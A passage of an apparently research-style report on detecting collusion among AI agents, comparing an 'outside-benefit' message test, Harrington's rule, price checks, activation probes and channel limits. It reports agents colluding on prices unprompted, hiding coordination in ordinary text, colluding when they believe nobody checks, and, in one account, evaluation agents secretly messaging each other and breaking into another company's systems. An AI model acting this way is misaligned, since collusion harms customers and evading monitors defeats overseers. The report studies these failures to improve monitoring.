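The table applies the basic test, without the influence condition, to some of these messages. In the markets, the nominal audience is the buyers; in the team tasks, it is whoever assigned the work.

| Message | Experiment | Told to collude? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seller unity continues to be our strongest tool" | Agrawal and colleagues | No | Flag |
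| "Best of luck this first hour!" | Agrawal and colleagues | No | Flag |
| A thinking-face emoji | Agrawal and colleagues | No | Flag, probably wrongly |
| "Let's rotate who gets the high bid" | *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | No | Flag |
| "Bid 50. I set ask 14. Trade at 32." | *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | No | Pass |
| "Please restore your benchmark prices" | Andon Labs | No | Flag |
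| "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" | *Colosseum* | No | Pass |
| "so we stay clear of the heavy poster work" | *Colosseum* | Yes | Flag |
| A false claim that a colleague is away | *Colosseum* | Yes | Pass, unless the monitor checks it |

In five sets of market experiments, sellers' agents colluded in readable messages although nobody told them to. These were the metal market, the eight-round auction, Andon Labs' simulations, Anthropic's pricing games with a private channel, and the markets without a code in Denamganaï's experiment. In all five, the sellers wrote to each other about keeping prices up, which is plainly useless to buyers. Counting individual messages instead of experiments gives a lower share, such as three-quarters in the auction report, and that figure depends on accepting the judge's view that the deals with buyers were collusion.

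Both figures probably overstate what a monitor would catch. Researchers publish the clearest examples they find, and the auction report quotes only from games that its judge scored 9 or 10, so collusion that read like ordinary business would have been less likely to be included.

The outside-benefit test also adds little in most of these cases. A monitor searching for price proposals would catch "Propose min ask at 70 USD" just as easily, and would also handle the emoji. The test did better on the friendly question about buyer interest and the one-word "wait", both from sellers who knew that someone was reading. If agents learn to expect monitoring, such messages may become more common, and the test more useful than these samples suggest.

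### From simulations to deployed agents

Simulations are a reasonable guide to what colluding agents write, but a poor guide to how often deployed agents will collude, because the frequency changes with almost every detail of the setup. Across different developers' models and several kinds of market, agents use much the same wording to propose price floors, promise not to undercut each other, plan to take turns and make threats. The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiments wrote similar things.

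What agents say when they coordinate depends partly on their instructions. Most of these agents were told to maximise profit and were not reminded of the law. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents played a pricing game without exchanging messages. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered their prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, which was close to cost and below the level expected from ordinary competition. A firm could easily give its agent the same instruction. But the metal sellers' CEO overrode an explicit warning about collusion with a few lines about profit margins, and real managers also press for profit.

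Many of the agents also suspected they were in a simulation. "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim," Opus 4.8 reasoned before it joined a cartel. An agent that colludes for this reason might refuse to cheat real customers. But Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be afraid of the consequences. It once turned down a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". A deployed agent with the same motives would collude more if it thought nobody was checking.

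The experimenters also gave competing sellers' agents a private channel to each other, which a real marketplace need not do. The thread that Ash's and Birch's agents share with the dentist is a more realistic place to apply the outside-benefit test, but none of these experiments shows what sellers' agents write when the customer can read all their messages.

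## How often would the test flag harmless messages?

Agents that aren't colluding also write many messages that help nobody. Studies of idle talk among agents and of other collusion monitors suggest that the outside-benefit test would raise many false alarms, although none measured its false-alarm rate.

### Why harmless agents write useless messages

Some harmless messages between agents are small talk. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents, and Futurism's *AI From Accounting* recounts that they discussed how their weekends had been. When he joked about holding an offsite, they began planning strategy sessions with ocean views, and they used up $30 of credits while he did other work. Dataconomy's *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed* (2025) reports that the agents had taken the joke as a command. If Ratliff had wanted an offsite, the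 same messages would have been useful to him, and a monitor could not have told the difference by reading them.

Other conversations go on because nothing ends them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to set targets and rein in discounts as its chief executive. Staff sometimes woke to find the two had been "dreamily chatting all night". In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement". Cash's message also contained a revenue figure, so a careless monitor might have passed it as a business report.

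Reports of checks that find nothing are harder to judge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent called Ash that was asked to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently modified file, waited about three minutes and declared the files stable. Such a report gives its reader nothing to do, but it was still worth sending because the check might have found a problem. A monitor that uses expected benefit would count that possibility, while one that looked only at what the reader did next would flag the report.

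The same researchers told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers were trying to cause a loop, so this doesn't show that agents fall into loops on their own. But the agents also went beyond their instructions and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Such an exchange would look a lot like collusion to a monitor.

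### How many messages a team can do without

Developers have tried to get rid of useless messages because every message costs money. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had four copies of GPT-3.5 answer exam questions together, then removed some of the connections between them at random. Removing 10 to 30 percent raised accuracy by up to 2.83 percent. Their system, AgentPrune, learns which connections to remove. Adding it to two existing agent frameworks reduced the text the agents had to read by 28 to 73 percent and changed scores on three benchmarks by −0.9 to +2.8 points.

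A later survey, *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025), also reports that many multi-agent systems do about as well after losing some of their links. Superfluous messages can even do harm. In *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025), scores fell by 4 to 5 points on three benchmarks when the system did not adjust how much weight each link between agents gets. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a group's accuracy fell as more copies of the same piece of evidence reached an agent.

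*PACE* (2026) gives one reason why so many messages are dispensable. If all the agents receive the same prompt, they can't add information by communicating, although one agent may still notice another's mistake. Giving each agent different evidence doesn't guarantee useful messages. In the paper's tests of this kind, the agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 6 percent of cases.

Most of these studies removed links, which doesn't show that each message was useless, because another message may have carried the same fact.

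Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, came closer to measuring single messages. In their main experiments, a helper model sent background knowledge to a receiver, and they compared the receiver's answers to questions with and without that message. For a pair of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the message changed 4 to 10 percent of the answers on two sets of science questions. For a pair with less than a tenth as many parameters, it changed about half.

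They then built a rule that skips the message when the receiver is already confident. In four settings where written messages improved accuracy, the rule skipped 59 to 80 percent of the messages on new questions and kept an estimated 76 to 95 percent of the improvement. In a separate test with three agents, it skipped a verifier's message on about 40 percent of 2,000 questions and kept nearly all of the 12.8 points the verifier added.

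So most of the helper's messages were worth very little to whoever wanted the answers, even though the helper was following its instructions exactly. The test's false-alarm rate here could be very high or very low, depending on how the monitor measures benefit. A monitor that measured it by rerunning the task could flag more than half of a harmless helper's messages. A language model that only read the messages would probably pass nearly all of them, because relevant background knowledge looks useful.

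### Duplicates and filler on Moltbook

Some of the highest figures come from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied its first three and a half days and found that 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates and 93.5 percent of comments got no reply. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reported that about 79 percent of posts were original, but 51 percent of comments were copies of templates, one of which appeared 10,637 times. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used a classifier on 40 days of comments and found that 64.6 percent had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

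Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this behaviour to the agents' instructions. Agents join Moltbook through OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook, looks through the feed and may write something. The instructions also tell it to "be the friend who shows up". An agent may therefore write only because a scheduled check is due. This is a problem for the outside-benefit test, which assumes that a sender with nothing to offer its audience is probably writing for someone else.

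Ayan (2026) found in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that 62.8 percent of posts over 61 days were cryptocurrency transactions rather than conversation, mostly short commands to create tokens. These are useless to other readers, but a separate program reads them and credits the tokens to the agent that posted them. The test would flag these posts if the monitor listed the forum's readers as the audience, but not if it listed the agent's owner.

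None of these shares is a false-alarm rate. A comment can be useful without taking part in an argument, and Ayan found that comments were closer in topic to their posts than chance would predict. Some of the duplicates weren't harmless, since Holtz's most common templates included promotions for a cryptocurrency. Humans may also have written or directed some of the posts, which Ayan couldn't check. An agent trying to sell chairs presumably writes less filler than one told to show up, so the share of useless messages is probably lower on a marketplace.

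### Harmless agents that look like colluders

A monitor can also raise false alarms about agents that only appear to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* introduces a benchmark to test for this, with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In the code reviews, a board decides whether to accept a change that contains a flaw, such as a password written into the code, and colluders push for approval. The committee discussions include 1,000 attempts at collusion, 412 of which succeeded, and four kinds of harmless look-alike.

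| Look-alike | Committee discussions | What the agents were told |
|---|---|---|
| Honest coordinators | 600 | Compare notes in a private channel, then give your own honest view |
| Refusers | 300 | The same instructions as the colluders, plus a note that you have decided not to go along |
| Open preference | 150 | Your department would find one option easier; say so openly |
| Cost pressure | 150 | A public note from the chair: budget and deadlines favour one option |

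The researchers mainly tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its words. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random colluder as more suspicious than a random harmless agent. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The probe from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* scored close to 1 in that paper's main tests. On the new benchmark, it scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing, and 0.60 at telling colluders from honest coordinators. A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code isn't public, so the researchers had to rebuild it. Their version flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers, 76 percent of honest coordinators and 19 percent of agents with no special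 instructions.

This weakness did not show in the original tests because every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A detector could therefore do well just by recognising the instruction.

The researchers then trained their own probe with the look-alikes as examples of harmless behaviour. It caught 86 percent of attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But when they removed the instruction to collude from what the model had read, the probe's score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59 percent of the discussions in which agents had been told to collude but never did. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join in, depended less on the instruction. But it caught only 45 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and its worst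 false alarms came from honest coordinators.

The outside-benefit test is applied to the text of messages, so the results for monitors that read the discussion are more relevant to it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two language models acting as judges caught 10 and 25 percent of attempts at collusion before the vote. They had little evidence to use, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued for the group's target in public. Both judges scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it, when they could see who had voted for the target.

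The benchmark didn't include the outside-benefit test, so we can only infer how it would treat the four look-alikes. The nominal audience would be whoever set up the committee. The test should do better than the probes on refusers, since it has no access to their instructions and their public messages are honest assessments. If it were also applied to the private channel, it might flag a refusal such as "I won't go along with this", because the refusal contributes nothing to the decision. That would be a bad mistake, because whoever set up the committee would very much want to know that someone had proposed collusion.

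Honest coordinators would probably get the most false flags. Sharing evidence helps the committee decide, but two agents comparing notes will also write things like "agreed, let's both look at that". Agents that favor an option should pass when they disclose their preference, since this helps others judge their arguments. They might be falsely flagged for arguing that an option is convenient for their own department, because that argument doesn't help someone who wants the best decision. Arguments about cost should pass, because a budget is a legitimate reason to prefer an option.

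### Ten collusive conversations in ten thousand

Even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes will raise mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 conversations, 10 of which are collusive, and the monitor has a recall of 80 percent. It then flags 8 of the 10. If p is the share of conversations that are collusive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

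| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Collusive conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 500 | 8 | 1.6 percent |
| 1 percent | about 100 | 8 | 7 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 10 | 8 | 44 percent |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a person who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 42 hours to find the eight cases. Catching all ten would raise the monitor's precision only from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. The better judge in the committee benchmark had a recall of 25 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A monitor with those rates would have a precision of about 2.4 percent.

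The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. In Andon Labs' business simulations, one model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. If one conversation in ten were collusive, a monitor with a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have a precision of 64 percent. The operators of a marketplace where collusion is common can therefore use a fairly crude test, but they won't know how common collusion is until they have investigated a good number of flags.

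It is also hard to confirm that a monitor has a very low false-alarm rate. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* used an extended set of 3,894 harmless committee discussions to check this, but a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag only about four of them.

### How far the remedies go

These calculations count conversations, but the basic test judges single messages, so each message in a harmless conversation is another chance for a false flag. Suppose a harmless conversation has 20 messages, and each has a 5 percent chance of being falsely flagged. If the mistakes are independent, 64 percent of harmless conversations will contain at least one. A monitor that judged the whole conversation, and acted only if it found three or more useless messages, would flag about 7.5 percent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because useless messages come in runs, as they did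 in Claudius and Cash's all-night chats. The rule would also miss Ash's single remark about holding at $90 next quarter.

The influence condition, which requires that a flagged message also change what the receiver does, could help more. Suppose 5 percent of harmless conversations contain a useless message, and a tenth of those messages affect the receiver, which is roughly the share for Li, Yang and colleagues' larger models. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.5 percent. If the monitor still caught eight of the ten collusive conversations, its precision would rise from 1.6 to about 14 percent. But if half of the useless messages affected the receiver, as they did with the smallest models, precision would rise to only about 3 percent.

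Useless messages can influence the receiver by accident. Li, Yang and colleagues also gave the receiver messages written for a different question, or put the answer options in a different order. Neither change gave any information about the right answer, yet the receiver's answers changed. And in a looping conversation, every message influences the next reply. The monitor should therefore count only effects on decisions such as prices and orders, and compare them with how much the receiver's decisions change when it reads an irrelevant message.

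Exempting routine messages takes little work and would remove a lot of flags. On Moltbook, seven templates accounted for 16.1 percent of the messages Holtz collected, so a monitor could have handled all of those with seven rules. Someone would have to check the templates first, since a few of the seven were advertisements. A marketplace could go further and replace "Thanks, noted" with a button that always sends the same words. An agent could then no longer hide a code in its wording, although it could still choose when to press the button.

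The monitor could also compare each thread with normal traffic for the same task. If sellers' agents usually write two pleasantries per sale, only a thread with many more would stand out. The task has to be the same because a threshold that works on one task can cause more false alarms on another. In the committee benchmark, researchers set a threshold that gave their probe a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on one task, then used it on the other. The rate rose to 2.5 percent when they moved to code reviews and 4.0 percent when they moved to committee discussions. In the arithmetic above, a rise from 1 to 4 percent would cut precision from 7 to 2 percent. In another test, the same probe flagged 28 percent of runs in which ordinary agents had only an honest prompt and a neutral invitation to talk in private. A monitor can correct its threshold using honest traffic from the new task, without examples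 of collusion.

Normal traffic can change quickly, however. When Moltbook redesigned its checklist in March 2026, the number of posts per day halved, so a threshold set in February would have been out of date. Normal traffic may also include collusion. If most of the sellers' agents on a marketplace already discuss price floors, a monitor that learned from their conversations would treat such talk as normal.

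Stopping agents from writing useless messages in the first place may be easier. Anthropic mostly stopped Cash's nightly rambling with firmer instructions. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until it became a step in their checklist, while hard limits on posting worked immediately. A marketplace could limit how many messages an agent may send per sale. Honest agents would have less room for filler, so a remark about next quarter's prices would be easier to notice.

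## What would the test miss, and would another test do better?

Sellers' agents can keep prices high without messaging each other, so the outside-benefit test has nothing to flag. The test also misses agents that coordinate while sending only messages that customers find useful, or that coordinate on a channel nobody monitors. Other tests catch some of these cases, but they need information that a marketplace may not have.

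### Collusion without messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents quickly settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In the main experiment, two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself, but could communicate with the other agent only through its price.

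The instructions came in two versions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and many of its runs came close to monopoly profits.

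Concern about price wars was part of the reason the agents charged high prices. When Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier round of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again, it charged more. A monitor could read such notes, but the outside-benefit test wouldn't flag them, because a warning about price wars is useful to the firm the agent works for.

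Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model and found weaker collusion. With the first version of the instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent for the second. Garra then tried to bring prices down. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the first version scored 0.57 without intervention and 0.24 when the instructions also warned that someone was monitoring the market. Adding a third seller that charged random prices lowered the score to −0.37, although some of that drop may be due to ordinary competition. Each score is an average of only seven runs.

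*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ from one another, as real firms do. In the table, a "patient" agent is one instructed to value future profits almost as much as current ones.

| Agents in the market | Average price | Above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
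| One patient agent and one that considers only the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The smaller model made little difference because it followed the larger one's price. Differences in patience and data mattered much more. Ash and Birch probably differ in both, so their agents may collude less than identical agents in a laboratory, unless both firms buy the same pricing service.

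### Messages that look like ordinary business

An announcement that helps both customers and rivals, such as a truthful notice of a price rise, passes the test because customers can use it. Agents can also coordinate for reasons unrelated to their messages. Suppose an investor buys large stakes in both Ash and Birch, and each firm tells its agent to maximise the investor's total return. An agent that undercuts the other then takes money from its own investor. Both agents might keep prices high while writing only about fabrics and delivery dates.

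The sellers in most market experiments wrote openly about price floors, but agents in other experiments have been far less open. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* includes tests in which agents colluded without being told to, and in one of these settings they put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In 57 percent of attempts in the committee benchmark, no colluder argued publicly for the group's target. If colluders' messages are as useful as everyone else's, the outside-benefit test won't flag them any more often. An agent can also hide a second meaning in ordinary text, and a monitor that judges only the ordinary meaning will miss it.

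### A message board that nobody monitored

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent should have worked alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. One agent asked for help with its task, and others found the request. The agents shared discoveries, divided up work, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents objected or refused to take part.

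METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But a flag is only useful if it reaches someone who understands it and can act. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, yet the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July didn't know about the board.

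If a monitor had applied the outside-benefit test to the board, the nominal audience would have been OpenAI, which wanted to learn what each agent could do by itself. Even a correct hint from another agent spoils that measurement, so nearly every message would have failed the test. But a much simpler rule, flagging any message between agents, would have worked as well because these agents had no permission to write to each other.

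The test is more useful where agents are allowed to talk to each other. OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not problematic behavior on its own", and it trains some agents to work in teams. In a team, the test can separate a hint about the shared task, which helps whoever set the task, from an offer to help tamper with the scoring, which doesn't.

### Judging what a message says about rivals

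Harrington proposes looking at the content of an announcement, particularly what the firm says about its competitors. He distinguishes statements about how the firm will respond to its rivals, what they should do, and what they will do. Ash's remark, "If others hold at $90 next quarter, so will we," is the first kind.

Harrington defines a firm's statement about its response as an invitation to collude if the response depends on something a competitor can predictably influence and the resulting behaviour would restrain trade, whether or not anyone else finds the statement useful. His rule therefore works better for messages with two audiences. The outside-benefit test would probably have passed AirTran's answer about bag fees because investors wanted to know, but Harrington's rule flags it because AirTran told Delta how it would respond to a fee.

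The rule would also flag a 2009 interview in a Dutch trade journal. An executive of KPN, a mobile operator with about half the market, said the company was happy with its share and would carefully start raising prices. If its share came under heavy pressure, KPN would "have to make other plans". Investors could learn a lot from this. But an internal email at T-Mobile, a competitor, called the new strategy a "dilemma" given T-Mobile's own plans to grow. Harrington points out that a price rise by KPN alone would have been an opportunity for a company that wanted more customers. It was a dilemma only if T-Mobile understood that KPN expected it to raise prices too.

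Statements about what rivals should do are usually easier to recognise. In 2009 the chief executive of Smithfield, a large American pork producer, told analysts that his company had cut production by 13 percent and that "somebody else has got to do something". Harrington also counts praise and criticism of competitors' past actions as such statements, since either can be a recommendation for the future.

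The table compares his rule with the outside-benefit test, assuming that a monitor judges each message as a whole.

| Message | Outside-benefit test | Harrington's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "If others hold at $90 next quarter, so will we" | Flag | Flag |
| The same remark, together with a delivery date | Pass | Flag |
| "Thanks, noted" | Flag, wrongly | Pass |
| "We had a busy month," as part of a scheme to detect secret discounts | Flag | Pass |
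| A container line's rate increase, without the full price | Flag, for most customers | Pass |
| "We'll match any lower quote" | Pass | Depends on whether matching would keep prices up |
| "Chairs will cost more in spring because timber has gone up" | Pass | Depends on whether the reason is true |

The rule passes the container line's announcement because it mentions only the line's own price. Harrington leaves such announcements out of his analysis, although he acknowledges that they can be anticompetitive. Announcements of this kind were central to the container case and the airline fare case, so a monitor that used only his three classes would miss two of the best-known examples of price signalling.

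The rule also works poorly for agents that work for the same firm. When one of Ash's agents writes "You write the listings, I'll check them," it is telling another agent what to do, which teammates constantly have to do. The outside-benefit test handles this case better because its result depends on what Ash gains.

### When a forecast is an invitation

Forecasts are the hardest of the three classes. Customers want to know whether prices will rise, and firms are often well placed to tell them. But a forecast can also come true because competitors treat it as a suggestion. Harrington notes that "we expect prices to rise" can mean that a price rise is likely or that everyone has a duty to join in.

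He suggests two warning signs. The first is that the forecast gives no credible outside cause, such as higher costs or stronger demand. The second is that no firm would want to do what the forecast describes unless the others did too. Suppose Ash's agent writes, "Prices should return to sensible levels next quarter." The message gives no cause, and Ash would be unlikely to raise its price alone if it had a warehouse full of unsold chairs. The forecast about timber looks much better on both counts, if timber really has become more expensive.

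The outside-benefit test can't distinguish between these two forecasts. A buyer who can wait until next quarter benefits from either one if it proves accurate, and a forecast that invites collusion proves accurate if the invitation succeeds.

Harrington's signs can separate them, but only if the monitor knows about timber prices and Ash's stock. Ash could also invent a cause. Listed companies that do this risk lawsuits from investors, but an agent on a marketplace may risk nothing. Even when the cause is real, such as a third chair seller leaving the marketplace, a forecast of higher prices could encourage Ash and Birch to raise theirs more than they otherwise would.

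How much this matters in practice is unclear. Harrington knows of no documented case in which a forecast was a disguised invitation. He also describes another way forecasts can help firms collude, which is by confirming a plan they have already communicated by other means. His example is the pork industry, where Tyson forecast falling supply soon after Smithfield's appeals. He cites a similar forecast by Hormel, but his footnote dates it to November 2008, about six months before the earliest Smithfield appeal he quotes, so it may have been just a forecast.

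### Checking prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues for checking outcomes because high prices themselves harm customers, and nobody can reliably establish how a model arrived at them.

Garra tested a check that also imposed a penalty. A program compared the average price with the competitive and monopoly prices and deducted money from sellers that kept charging too much. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. With the first version of the instructions, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.08, close to the competitive level.

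The penalty also applied to sellers that were behaving fairly well. With the second version of the instructions, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged about 3 percent below the competitive level, yet the penalty took 1.6 percent of profits, compared with 4.7 percent with the first version.

Garra's program could calculate the competitive price because the experiment's designers had chosen the costs and the demand formula. A marketplace would have to estimate both, and the choice of benchmark can change the result a great deal. In the table above, five agents charged only 3 percent more than the competitive price for two sellers. If the other settings stayed the same, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers. The five agents would then have charged about 15 percent above that price, and a monitor using the two-seller benchmark would not have flagged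 them.

Agents may also adapt to the check. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried three kinds of oversight on pricing agents: recording their prices, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. Vetoes lowered Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while requests to revise worked better on DeepSeek-Chat V3, lowering its prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three and tended to be just under the limit. Reading the agents' private notes and public justifications was no substitute, because neither reliably revealed their strategies.

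Checking only for prices that move together would also miss agents that divide a market between them. This happened in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where agents decided how much of several products to supply. If Ash sold only chairs and Birch only tables, both could overcharge without matching prices. The monitor would also need to check which agent sells which products.

### Reading the models' internal activity

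Probes could in principle find coordination that appears in neither messages nor prices. NARCBench, the benchmark in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tests whether they work on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained probes on committee discussions and applied them to a card game in which colluders sent hidden signals. On each of four open models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. However, the probes carried over only partly to agents that colluded without being instructed to.

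*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) found a similar limit. The NARCBench probes averaged 0.99 on new scenarios of the kind they were trained on, but 0.73 on tasks with a different structure. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of collusion, which exist only for tactics that somebody has anticipated.

Molinari and Bettineschi therefore tried a method without labels. It looks for concepts that appear in two agents' internal activity but not in the other agents'. The method scored 0.92 on the familiar kind of scenario and 0.52, little better than guessing, on the differently structured tasks. Agents in those tasks had different jobs, so an honest pair could share concepts that the others lacked.

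A marketplace usually can't use either method, because it can't see inside Ash's or Birch's models. A firm that runs open models on its own computers could probe its own agents, but one that rents a commercial model would normally need the developer's help.

### Restricting the channel

A marketplace can also decide in advance what sellers' agents can write. It might replace the free-text thread with a form for price, quantity and delivery date, which would have no field for Ash's remark about next quarter. The marketplace would in effect apply the outside-benefit test once to each field, instead of to every message, and remove any field that buyers can't use. The airline settlements similarly banned labels that pointed to empty footnotes.

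Idowu and colleagues treat the container settlement as a model for AI agents because it changed what firms could publish and imposed no fines. They also describe sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice.

Hiding information can reduce collusion even between agents that never write to each other. In the pricing experiment above, agents charged 22 percent over the competitive price when each could see the other's past prices, and 7 percent when only one could. The chair marketplace could show each quote only to the buyer. But Ash could pose as a buyer to get Birch's price, and real buyers would find it harder to judge whether a quote was fair.

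A form also blocks useful messages that its designers didn't foresee, such as a question about whether the chairs will fit in the dentist's lift. And it can't stop sellers from signalling through prices, as Anthropic's agents did when they matched one another's prices through a public board of listings. The agents in OpenAI's evaluations had no approved channel and made their own, so someone still has to check that a restriction is working.

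| Test | What it needs | What it catches | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-benefit test | The messages and a description of what the audience wants | Remarks that only a rival or fellow colluder can use, even vague ones | Flags small talk and passes messages with two audiences |
| Harrington's rule | The messages and a list of who competes with whom | Invitations to rivals, even if others find them useful | Passes announcements about a firm's own plans and struggles with forecasts |
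| Outcome check | Prices, sales and an estimate of the competitive price | High prices, with or without messages | Acts late and may mistake higher costs for collusion |
| Probe | Access to the model's internal activity and, usually, labelled examples | Hidden coordination similar to the examples | Becomes unreliable on unfamiliar tasks |
| Channel restriction | Control over how the agents communicate | Prevents extra remarks instead of detecting them | Blocks some useful messages and may push agents to another channel |

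### Does low outside benefit add anything?

Including the outside-benefit test could help catch remarks that a content rule has no category for, such as "Best of luck this first hour!" or "We had a busy month." The test can also flag messages before prices have moved, which an outcome check can't do.

Checking whether messages benefit customers could also help a monitor sort the flags raised by Harrington's rule. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 conversations are collusive, and that his rule flags six of these and about 100 harmless ones, so about 6 percent of its flags are correct. Now suppose the monitor keeps only the flags on messages that are also useless to customers, and that five of the six collusive conversations remain flagged.

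The gain depends on what the 100 false alarms were. If most were honest forecasts and promises to match a lower quote, which customers can use, perhaps only five false alarms would remain and precision would rise to 50 percent. But if most were idle remarks about competitors, which are of no use to customers, 80 or so might remain. Precision would still be about 6 percent, and the monitor would have lost a collusive case with almost no improvement in precision. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of message is more common among the false alarms.

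This way of combining the tests would also clear some of the messages that make Harrington's rule attractive, including AirTran's answer to the analyst. Harrington would not excuse a statement about how a firm will respond to its rivals, even if investors find it useful. A monitor could follow him and consider usefulness only for forecasts, where he too sees legitimate reasons to speak. It would then wrongly flag some price-matching promises.

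The case against the outside-benefit test is that it may catch little that the other tests miss. Most of the collusive messages in published market experiments openly propose prices or threaten retaliation, so a content rule would find them. Outcome checks cover collusion between sellers that don't write to each other. The remaining cases are mostly vague remarks such as "wait", and to catch those the monitor also has to deal with every "Thanks, noted". Having agents communicate through a form with no free-text field would prevent both kinds of message, so no one would have to judge them.

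That argument is weaker for agents that need free text to do their jobs and know that a monitor checks for talk about prices. The metal seller that sent "Best of luck this first hour!" was in this position.
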